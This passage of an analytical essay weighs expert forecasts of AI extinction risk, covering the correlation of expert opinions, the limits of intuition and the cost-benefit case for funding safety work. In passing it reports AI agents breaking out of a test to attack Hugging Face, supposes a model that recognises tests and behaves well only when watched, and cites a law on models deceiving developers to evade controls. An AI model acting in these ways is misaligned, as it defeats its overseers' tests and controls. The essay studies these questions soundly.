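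Melanie Mitchell has agreed with LeCun for years. In June 2023 they debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto, arguing that AI does not pose an existential threat. After the attack on Hugging Face, she blamed the people who had built an unsafe test, which suggests that she has not changed her mind about where the danger comes from.

TVW quotes LeCun as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly everything they read through AI. Some people might count permanent control of that kind as severe disempowerment of the human species. A researcher who shared LeCun's fear could therefore have given a high probability in the AI Impacts survey without expecting anyone to die.

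## How much weight expert agreement can bear

Most people who hear that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent cannot check the reasoning behind the number. They have to decide whom to believe, as jurors do when two doctors disagree about how someone died. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He listed five things she can look at:

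1. the arguments each expert gives;
2. how many other experts agree;
3. what qualified people think of each expert, including the degrees and prizes they have awarded;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

### Trying the list on AI

In most scientific disputes, a novice can't check the experts' premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks this is weak but real evidence that the first expert knows more, though he warns that a smooth speaker may only be well rehearsed.

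Outsiders can follow an unusually large part of the argument about extinction. They don't need a degree in machine learning to judge whether people would turn off a dangerous machine in time, or whether AI that improves slowly is safer than AI that improves fast. But checking which side has left objections unanswered doesn't settle the argument, because Barnett and colleagues replied at length to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the book's defenders replied to them.

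Prizes don't settle the question either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award and still disagree about the risk. The award recognised their work on neural networks, not their predictions about how neural networks will affect the world.

Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports on research sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent when a drug company was the sponsor. People on both sides of the AI argument have interests of this kind, so checking for them doesn't separate the two sides well. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert will have it too. For example, researchers who compete with other fields for funding may get into the habit of exaggerating their evidence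 to outsiders.

He thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see who was right. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. If it comes true, no one will be left to check it, and if humanity survives, that won't show that someone who put the risk at 10 per cent was wrong, because they also thought survival was more likely.

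Laypeople can check smaller predictions along the way. Anyone who said in 2023 that AI agents would soon break out of a test and attack another company deserves credit. But being right about how AI systems behave is little evidence that the same person can predict how many people would survive a plague.

*Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, a paper on expert witnesses, separates "show-it" expertise, which other people can see and measure at once, from "know-it" expertise, which they mostly can't. This distinction is a quick way to tell when to be careful with expert opinion. Building AI well is show-it expertise, because a programmer can show you within minutes that her program works. Someone who predicts how civilisation will end can't demonstrate that the prediction is right.

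### When experts can trust their own judgement

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experts develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings contain regular patterns and they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters whose intuitions were often right. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

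Some nurses in newborn intensive care units, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were relying on a set of signs, some of them not in any medical textbook. The nurses had seen many sick babies and had learned within days whether each hunch was right.

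Long-range political forecasting has neither patterns that anyone can learn nor quick feedback. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for years and found that the experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible, so they don't blame the experts.

Experts have even less evidence to learn from when they forecast extinction from AI. No one has observed a superintelligence once, let alone often enough to learn how one behaves. Feedback on a forecast would take years or decades to arrive, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to learn from it.

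The feedback that AI companies do get may even mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was giving them the disease. An AI company could fool itself in a similar way. If it trains a model until the model stops misbehaving in tests, and the model has learned to recognise tests, each good result will make the staff more confident without making anyone safer.

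Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is right. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't reliably tell their good intuitions from their bad ones, and that their confidence often depends on how coherent a story is, even when there is little evidence for it. Accounts of AI takeover and explanations of why it is impossible can both be very coherent.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise in test pilots, insurance analysts and people who judge livestock, but poor performance in stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Mizrahi therefore goes too far in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* when he argues, as a general rule, that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices, or even than chance, and that they suffer from much the same biases.

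Their conditions apply to intuition, but experts can sometimes calculate instead. The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the air had never seen that happen, but they could work out the answer. No one has found a similar calculation for AI, so when a researcher puts the risk at 10 per cent, the number is mostly intuition, formed without any relevant experience. Her arguments may still be good, and others can judge them separately from the number.

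### A thousand opinions that count as ten

A thousand experts who agree may count for no more than one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, you learn nothing more by asking his followers, however many there are.

Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't, and you start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that it is real. One warning should raise your estimate to about 10 per cent. Ten such warnings from people who reached their views independently should raise it to about 98 per cent. But if the other nine only repeat what the first one said, your estimate should stay at about 10 per cent.

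The agreement of the other nine adds no evidence even if each has only an 80 per cent chance of going along with the first expert, as long as that chance is the same whether he is right or wrong. Goldman argues that an extra expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first one been mistaken.

Most real experts fall somewhere between independent thinkers and followers. A simple formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

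effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between their errors. If one expert's mistake tells you nothing about another's, r is 0, and if they all make the same mistake, it is 1. With 1,000 experts and an r of only 0.1, the result is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 ÷ 100.9 ≈ 10

| Experts asked | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
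|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 3 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so if r is 0.1, even a survey of a million people would be worth only ten independent opinions. AI Impacts' 2023 survey got 2,778 replies. That many replies can show quite precisely what people who answer such surveys think, but much less precisely whether they are right.

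Nobody knows r for forecasts of extinction, because estimating it would require comparing many forecasts with what happened. There are good reasons to think it is well above zero. Researchers who worry about AI have often read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or heard the argument from someone who had, and sceptics read one another too. People who have never met can also share a mistake because they learned the same methods or watched the same demonstration of a new model.

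A survey that asks experts only for the probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't provide enough information to combine their answers, because the right method depends on the evidence behind them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of two experts, one of whom says 15 per cent and the other 20. If they have separate evidence, and each is fairly sure that the remaining 85 or 80 per cent means no catastrophe, their evidence against catastrophe adds up and the combined figure falls to about 4 per cent. If each has some evidence for catastrophe and doesn't know about the rest, neither has evidence against it, and the combined strength of their evidence for catastrophe rises to 32 per cent. If they have only read the same articles and interpreted them differently, the combined figure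 should lie between their two answers.

The larger group therefore doesn't automatically deserve more trust. Goldman says that if creationists ever outnumbered biologists who accept evolution, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists, because they depend more on a few leaders. Someone comparing the people in AI who are worried with those who aren't would have to find out how much each group depends on a few leaders, and counting their members doesn't show that.

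### Who becomes an expert, and who replies

Most theologians believe in God, but this is weak evidence that God exists, because people who already believe are more likely to study theology. AI safety has the same problem. People who fear that AI will kill everyone have a strong reason to become safety researchers, and those who find the idea silly will choose other work.

Field asked people to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. He had only about ten safety researchers, but a gap of two points on a five-point scale is large. Studying the danger may lead people to take it seriously, or those who already take it seriously may be more likely to study it. Researchers could test this by asking doctoral students about the risk before they choose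 a subject and again five years later.

Selection affects the rest of the field too, and not always in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people go into AI because they think it can change the world, and anyone who believes a technology is that powerful can easily imagine it doing terrible harm. But people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse it or leave, as Coxon did, so the companies keep people who worry less. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people with a high p(doom) are more likely to take up forecasting as a hobby, which would raise forecasters' estimates.

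Surveys add another filter, because worried and unworried researchers may reply at different rates. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and 2,000 of them are worried. If 20 per cent of the worried reply but only 10 per cent of the others do, a third of the replies will come from worried people. If the rates are reversed, because the worried are tired of the subject or afraid of their employers, the share will be 11 per cent. The true share is 20 per cent in both cases, and surveying more people would not correct the error if the reply rates stayed the same.

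### Whose subject is this?

No single profession covers every part of the question of whether AI could cause human extinction, so an expert in one relevant field has to take other people's word for the rest. Machine-learning researchers know most about how quickly systems are improving and whether training gives them the goals their makers want. Security specialists know more about whether a system could break out of a company's network and stay hidden. Biologists and epidemiologists know more about whether a disease could reach nearly everyone. Historians and political scientists have studied how governments respond to warnings, and economists know how long it takes an industry to replace its workers.

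Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. A financial analyst may be very good at judging whether a firm will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap. Neither the expert nor the audience can easily see where the skill stops.

Ball, a science writer, thinks that journalists don't look for that boundary. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he told them to think about the attack on Hugging Face. Ball says that he could have made up that story himself without inside knowledge, and that the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything better. He complains that nobody seems curious about how Hubinger got his 10 per cent. He thinks the press is just as gullible about good news. When Demis Hassabis of Google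 DeepMind predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, reporters repeat it, although the prediction baffles drug developers.

The essay in Prospect gives another example, in which Hinton backed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." In the same essay, Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and says that countering the technology companies' power takes many kinds of expertise.

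She and Ball are right that a Nobel prize for work on neural networks doesn't make someone an authority on human extinction. But a critic's knowledge has to be relevant too. Ball says that Hinton's claims about conscious AI leave cognitive scientists in despair. They may well be right about consciousness, but a system could break into a power station's network without being conscious, so their objection isn't relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

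The subheading of Ball's article goes further and calls people who work in the industry less reliable commentators. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest it is more useful to listen to people who build AI models about what the next model could do, because they have made such predictions many times and found out within months whether they were right. They have had no such practice at predicting what happens to governments, hospitals and food supplies afterwards. On those subjects, Hubinger is an intelligent layperson who has thought about the question more than most.

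Experts from several fields can each be asked only about the part of a question they know. RAND's team did something like this when it asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try to. A biologist who thinks superintelligence is nonsense can still estimate how severe a plague an automated laboratory could produce. This gives better answers about each part, but someone still has to combine them, and no profession trains people to do that.

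### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case against governments using p(doom) as a guide. They ask how a forecaster could persuade someone who doubts her estimate, and find only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as car insurers do with accidents among similar drivers in the same city. There are no similar cases for extinction from AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anybody can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

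She could also use a theory. Astronomers have never seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust it would throw up and whether crops would fail. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the danger from AI depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how governments will react to them.

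That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

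A forecaster could still ask people to trust her because of her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always states it. The second does too, except that she says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. You would have to check about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing that the first is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. This is because the two forecasters differ only on rare events, and even there the difference in their scores is tiny. Someone could therefore have a superb record and still exaggerate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

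One of the scoring methods also encourages this. A forecaster who says an event is impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who says 1 per cent loses almost nothing if it doesn't. Anyone who is unsure does better picking a number near the top of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials don't know what to do with p(doom) estimates anyway. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 per cent and called that optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to ignore such figures, reject restrictions on AI development, and choose policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. They believe a democratic state needs reasons it can explain before it limits what people may do, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

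Michael Vermeer of RAND made a similar complaint when he called predictions of extinction "prophecies". In a remark quoted in the Los Angeles Times, he said that people usually present these predictions as quantitative forecasts from someone with the expertise to make them.

This is a very strong case against treating Hubinger's 10 per cent as a measurement, like the failure rate of a bridge, that could be used to calculate a budget.

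### Doubt in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk also weakens that claim. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a policy would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should make sense if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

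Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave out the reasons why because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government considering a ban, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. Similarly, a court may have to acquit a man because the evidence against him is weak, but the acquittal doesn't show that he is harmless.

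The same doubts apply to LeCun's estimate that the risk of extinction is effectively zero. He also has no past cases to draw on and no tested theory of superintelligence, and his intuition has had as little feedback as Hinton's.

Disagreement among experts doesn't support a figure near zero. Suppose one group of experts says 20 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent, and you think there is only one chance in ten that the first group is right. Your own estimate should then be

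0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 2%

To get down to 0.2 per cent, you would have to be 99.5 per cent sure that the worried group is wrong, and very few people have good reason to be that sure.

The obvious danger in this arithmetic is that anyone could use it to frighten you by announcing a large number. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what you would do if they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. You would rightly ignore them, because they would have given you no reason to think they had even one chance in ten of being right. The worried AI researchers can describe how a system might come to resist control, and some weak systems have already done a few of the things they describe. These reasons give their view some weight, though they don't establish how much.

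Lohn thinks the trouble comes from asking for a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star has a strength of 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you guess from the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The three figures measure different things, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is a measure of how much you don't know.

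Two groups of experts could agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and still give probabilities of 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent. In one of Lohn's examples, both groups have the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe. The sceptics think they also have a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group thinks it has almost none and that nearly everything else is unknown. The two groups would do better to argue about the evidence against catastrophe than about each other's numbers. Lohn suggests that politicians who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

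One weakness of his method, which he partly admits, is that the new figures are also attempts to measure something nobody can measure. High plausibility also means less than it seems to, because if people know almost nothing about the effects of superintelligence, it is highly plausible that it will kill everyone and just as plausible that it will cure every disease. Such ignorance means nobody can confidently rule out a disaster, but it gives no positive reason to expect one.

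### What climate scientists have that AI researchers lack

People who want the public to listen to AI researchers sometimes compare the researchers with climate scientists, nearly all of whom agree that humans are warming the planet. That agreement deserves great weight mainly because of how the climate scientists reached it.

Climate scientists made predictions that others could check. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the air near the ground and cool the stratosphere. Measurements from weather balloons and satellites later showed both. The evidence also comes from sources that are unlikely to share errors, such as thermometers, ice cores and measurements of ocean heat, so the correlation in the formula is low. Scientists at Exxon agreed too, even though the company would have preferred a different answer.

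Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that climate scientists can calculate what will happen if nobody tries to cut emissions, but that it is much harder to say what would happen if nobody tried to make AI safe. Companies have to make their products do what customers want to sell them, and some of that work also makes the products easier to control. Two researchers who give different probabilities may differ only in how much of this ordinary engineering they assume.

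Climate scientists also agree much less about things they can't measure. They think that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, which is a wide range after more than a century of work. They have no consensus on the chance that warming will destroy civilisation. Estimating the probability of extinction from AI is much more like estimating that chance than like determining whether the planet is getting warmer.

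AI researchers do agree on a more modest point. Most people in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 42 per cent thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Because people who disagree this much about the future still want someone to work on the danger, a layperson can safely conclude that concern about it isn't a fringe obsession and that it deserves serious research, but not that the risk is 10 per cent, or even above 1 per cent.

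The lack of a stronger consensus is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. A few years later another Swedish physicist, Knut Ångström, reported an experiment that seemed to show extra carbon dioxide would make hardly any difference, and most scientists believed him until better measurements in the 1950s showed he was wrong. Agreement among AI researchers could gain weight in the same way if those who expect a loss of control said in advance which failures should appear in weaker systems, and laboratories with no stake in the answer looked for them.

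## How much priority a small or unknown chance of extinction deserves

Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than whatever it interrupts. A smoke alarm takes a cook's attention away from the soup, but we wouldn't call it a distraction if the kitchen were on fire. Even if someone proved that every hour spent on extinction risk would otherwise have gone to fixing biased software, they would still have to argue that biased software deserved the time more.

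### Counting the people now alive

One way to compare a possible disaster with a certain harm is to work out its expected cost, which is the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they will. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. For any work meant to prevent extinction,

expected lives saved = people alive × chance of extinction × share of that chance the work removes

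If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. Work that reduced the chance by a thousandth, from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent, would save 82,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the same proportional reduction would save only 820.

Whether that is a lot depends on what else the money could do. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, complained on the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that its donors had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety and away from charities that save a life for about $5,000. The host's tally was lower, at about $180 million for all AI safety work in 2024. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved about 36,000 people.

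If the AI work removed a thousandth of the danger, it would beat the charities only if the chance of extinction was above 0.44 per cent. That threshold lies between the 2022 forecasting tournament's two medians, 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for AI experts, so the two groups would spend the money differently. The figure of a thousandth is also invented. If a year's work removed only a ten-thousandth of the danger, the chance would have to be above 4.4 per cent, higher than either median.

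In *antimonyanthony's shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer antimonyanthony argues that it isn't enough to show that extinction is likely within our lifetimes; someone must also show that work to prevent it reduces the danger by enough to do more good than spending on global health or animal welfare.

Work meant to reduce the risk of extinction might increase it. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI over safety and then built one of its strongest rivals. Suppose a programme has a 50 per cent chance of removing a thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, and a 40 per cent chance of adding the same amount. Its expected benefit is 8,200 lives, compared with 82,000 if it were certain to succeed.

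Work on present AI harms would also struggle to match cheap life-saving charities. Nobody has a good estimate of what it costs to prevent one wrongful arrest, and most of these harms don't kill anyone. A critic who rejects work on extinction because bed nets save more lives per dollar would have to reject most campaigns against biased software for the same reason.

### What a government would pay

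Rich countries' governments spend far more than $5,000 to save one of their own citizens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that American agencies use for things like road safety. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would together cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

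Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 per cent a year, because the benefit might come only at the end of the decade. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

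The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is a guess, though a modest one. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

Their package also has little to do with AI. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for protection against disease. They argue that the spending on disease would be worthwhile even if it only prevented pandemics about as bad as COVID-19, which happen roughly once a century. There is no comparable record of AI disasters to support the same argument for AI spending.

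By this method, the $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the chance of catastrophe over the decade is 1 per cent, the work has to remove only about a 650th of that risk. But if it is 1 in 100,000, even eliminating the risk would not be worth the money.

### Where future generations come in

None of these sums includes people who haven't been born yet. Longtermists think making the distant future go well should be an important moral priority, and many think it should be the most important one. AlgorithmWatch, which is critical of longtermism, defines it by the stronger version, in which effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On the longtermist view, the loss from extinction includes everyone who might have lived in the future, as well as the 8.2 billion people alive now. An essay from Global Disconnect quotes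 Nick Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth vastly more than a billion lives.

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use this argument, because it would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care, and pay for underground colonies where people lived in isolation and trained to rebuild civilisation. It would soon lose the support of most voters. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund more modest refuges if citizens were willing to pay for them.

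Thorstad criticises the longtermist calculation on its own assumptions. In a simple version of his argument, every century carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 per cent, humanity can expect to survive for four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, removing it would raise the expected future from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because removing a higher risk is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity probably won't last as long afterwards. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad advises people who want to reduce existential risk to stop trying to convince others that it is already high.

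Longtermists can avoid this result if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, perhaps because it will have learned to control AI. Surviving this century would then secure a very long future. Thorstad doubts this. According to a *Summary* of another of his papers, he thinks the leading models exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disagrees, and cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people. Dividing that number by a trillion to correct for exaggeration still leaves 10⁴⁰. But if such a large correction hardly changes a method's answer, the method is a poor guide to how to spend money.

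Thorstad's argument doesn't affect the calculation for people now alive. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

Leaving out future generations can also turn the calculation against caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that worked as intended would give them 400. Building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 90 per cent. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster still. In a note to the online version, he stresses that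 the paper leaves out other important factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position "abhorrent".

The extra centuries of life are at least as speculative as any p(doom). The example also leaves out the option of waiting. If ten more years of work made the superintelligence much safer, only the people who died during those ten years would lose by the delay. Many people would refuse Bostrom's surgery even if the example's assumptions were correct. They might object to gambling with other people's lives without their consent, or want humanity to continue after they are dead. Someone can want humanity to continue without believing that future people outweigh everyone alive.

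### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the name "Pascal's mugging" to a problem with multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion people in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but if you think there is one chance in a quadrillion that he isn't, handing over the wallet saves a billion lives in expectation. If you tell him the odds are worse than that, he can promise to save more people.

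This is a good objection to Bostrom's billionth of a billionth, but it is much weaker when the calculation includes only people now alive, because the number of deaths can't exceed 8.2 billion. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be about eight, and a sensible government would spend the money on something else. A 1 per cent chance isn't tiny, either, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

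Reducing a large danger can be worthwhile even if one person's contribution has only a tiny chance of making the difference. A critic could argue that this tiny chance is the probability that matters. But the taxes one household pays towards a flood barrier are also very unlikely to decide whether it gets built. The barrier can still be worth building, and it can't be built unless somebody pays for it.

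Nobody can check the worried AI researchers' numbers or the mugger's, but the researchers' reasons are good enough to justify spending some money to find out whether they are right. Those reasons don't justify treating 82 million expected deaths as a fact and comparing every other cause with it.

### People who are being harmed now

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects to the whole comparison as unjust. In a Slate interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe are already at risk from AI systems. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged implies that harms to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

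One reply is that extinction would kill low-wage workers too. Most of the 8.2 billion people in the calculation are not privileged, and many live in countries with no say in how companies build AI. A warning about extinction also doesn't require anyone to wait before dealing with other harms.

But Whittaker is right to ask whose fears get attention. A rich man will probably never have an algorithm decide whether he gets parole or housing benefit, so extinction may be the only AI danger he can imagine happening to him. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics explain elites' interest in extinction this way. If they are right, that is a reason to check whether wealthy donors and executives give the danger more weight than its probability justifies. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* argues that talk of existential risk is far removed from how people use AI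 today, and that the economic and physical threats AI already poses fall hardest on the most vulnerable.

Someone who shares this concern could use the same arithmetic but give extra weight to harms to disadvantaged people. If those harms counted ten times as much, work on present harms would look ten times as valuable. But lowering the estimated chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make work on preventing extinction look a hundred times less valuable, so uncertainty about that probability could easily affect the comparison more than the weight does.

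The stronger version of the objection appeals to justice instead of arithmetic. A man jailed because software mistook his face for someone else's has been wronged, and a judge shouldn't ask whether releasing him is the best use of public money. Likewise, the danger of nuclear war was no excuse for leaving the Navajo miners without compensation. A company that sells discriminatory software can't excuse itself by pointing to its spending on superintelligence safety. This argument is convincing for people whom a government or company has already wronged, but it doesn't determine how to divide a research budget.

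BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) asks for work on "AI justice" as well as AI safety, which is compatible with taking extinction seriously. It calls for fairer automated decisions, accountability for the companies behind them, and a say for the people whose data trains the systems.

### Important or urgent

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the Statement on AI Risk appeared. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories believed that existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was a long way off, harms already happening should come first.

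This leaves out dangers that are some way off but take a long time to prevent. If a town's dam may fail in 15 years and a replacement takes 12 years to build, the town needs to start soon. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories expected dangerous AI only after an unforeseeable scientific advance. It is less safe to assume this of the people giving the warning in 2026, when Hubinger speaks of the next ten years.

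They also argue that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could cause the same harms well before any AI could cause them by itself. That is probably true of a plague, since once an AI can help design one, all it takes is a human who wants to release it. But the July attack on Hugging Face shows that some harms can happen without a malicious human.

They make their best point when they ask why anyone should trust society to handle the dangers of future AI if it won't handle those of current AI. A regulator that can't make a bank explain why its software refused a loan is unlikely to do better with a machine smarter than the regulator's staff. They also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome that question, since they want nobody to build it.

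### Comparing the remedies

People can disagree completely about the probability of extinction and still support the same law. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further and argues that researchers can reduce the risk of extinction by working on pressing present problems, without anybody making extinction a global priority. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, accepts some overlap but thinks the remedies for superintelligence are quite different from those for deepfakes, or even for terrorists who use AI to make a disease. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the world will happen to address superintelligence adequately while working on something else.

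| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find discrimination in hiring or benefits software | Find models that hide what they can do |
| Incident reporting | Reveals that one product is failing in many places | Reveals dangerous behaviour while systems are still weak |
| Liability | Pays victims and makes carelessness expensive | Limited, since nobody could sue after extinction |
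| Whistleblower protection | Exposes harms that a company knows about | Exposes dangers in models the public hasn't seen |
| Right to appeal an automated decision | Direct | Almost none |
| Tests for resisting shutdown | Small | Direct |
| Limits on open models | Mixed, since users may come to depend on a few firms | Slow the spread of dangerous models |

The first four measures can serve both aims, but only if lawmakers write them that way. For example, California's SB 53, the 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks, includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

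The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A company that discovers that its model gives worse medical advice to Black patients would not have to report it under this law. The definition may even be too narrow for people who worry about extinction. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so an attack like that would count only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deception.

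The special protection for whistleblowers is limited too. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X, so he would probably not qualify. Neither would a colleague who reported discrimination, though other laws might protect her.

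California could fix this by widening both definitions. More companies would then have to file, and the office would need enough staff to notice a serious report among thousands of minor ones. But the state already has the office and the deadlines, so extending them to discrimination or dangerous medical advice would cost much less than creating a second system.

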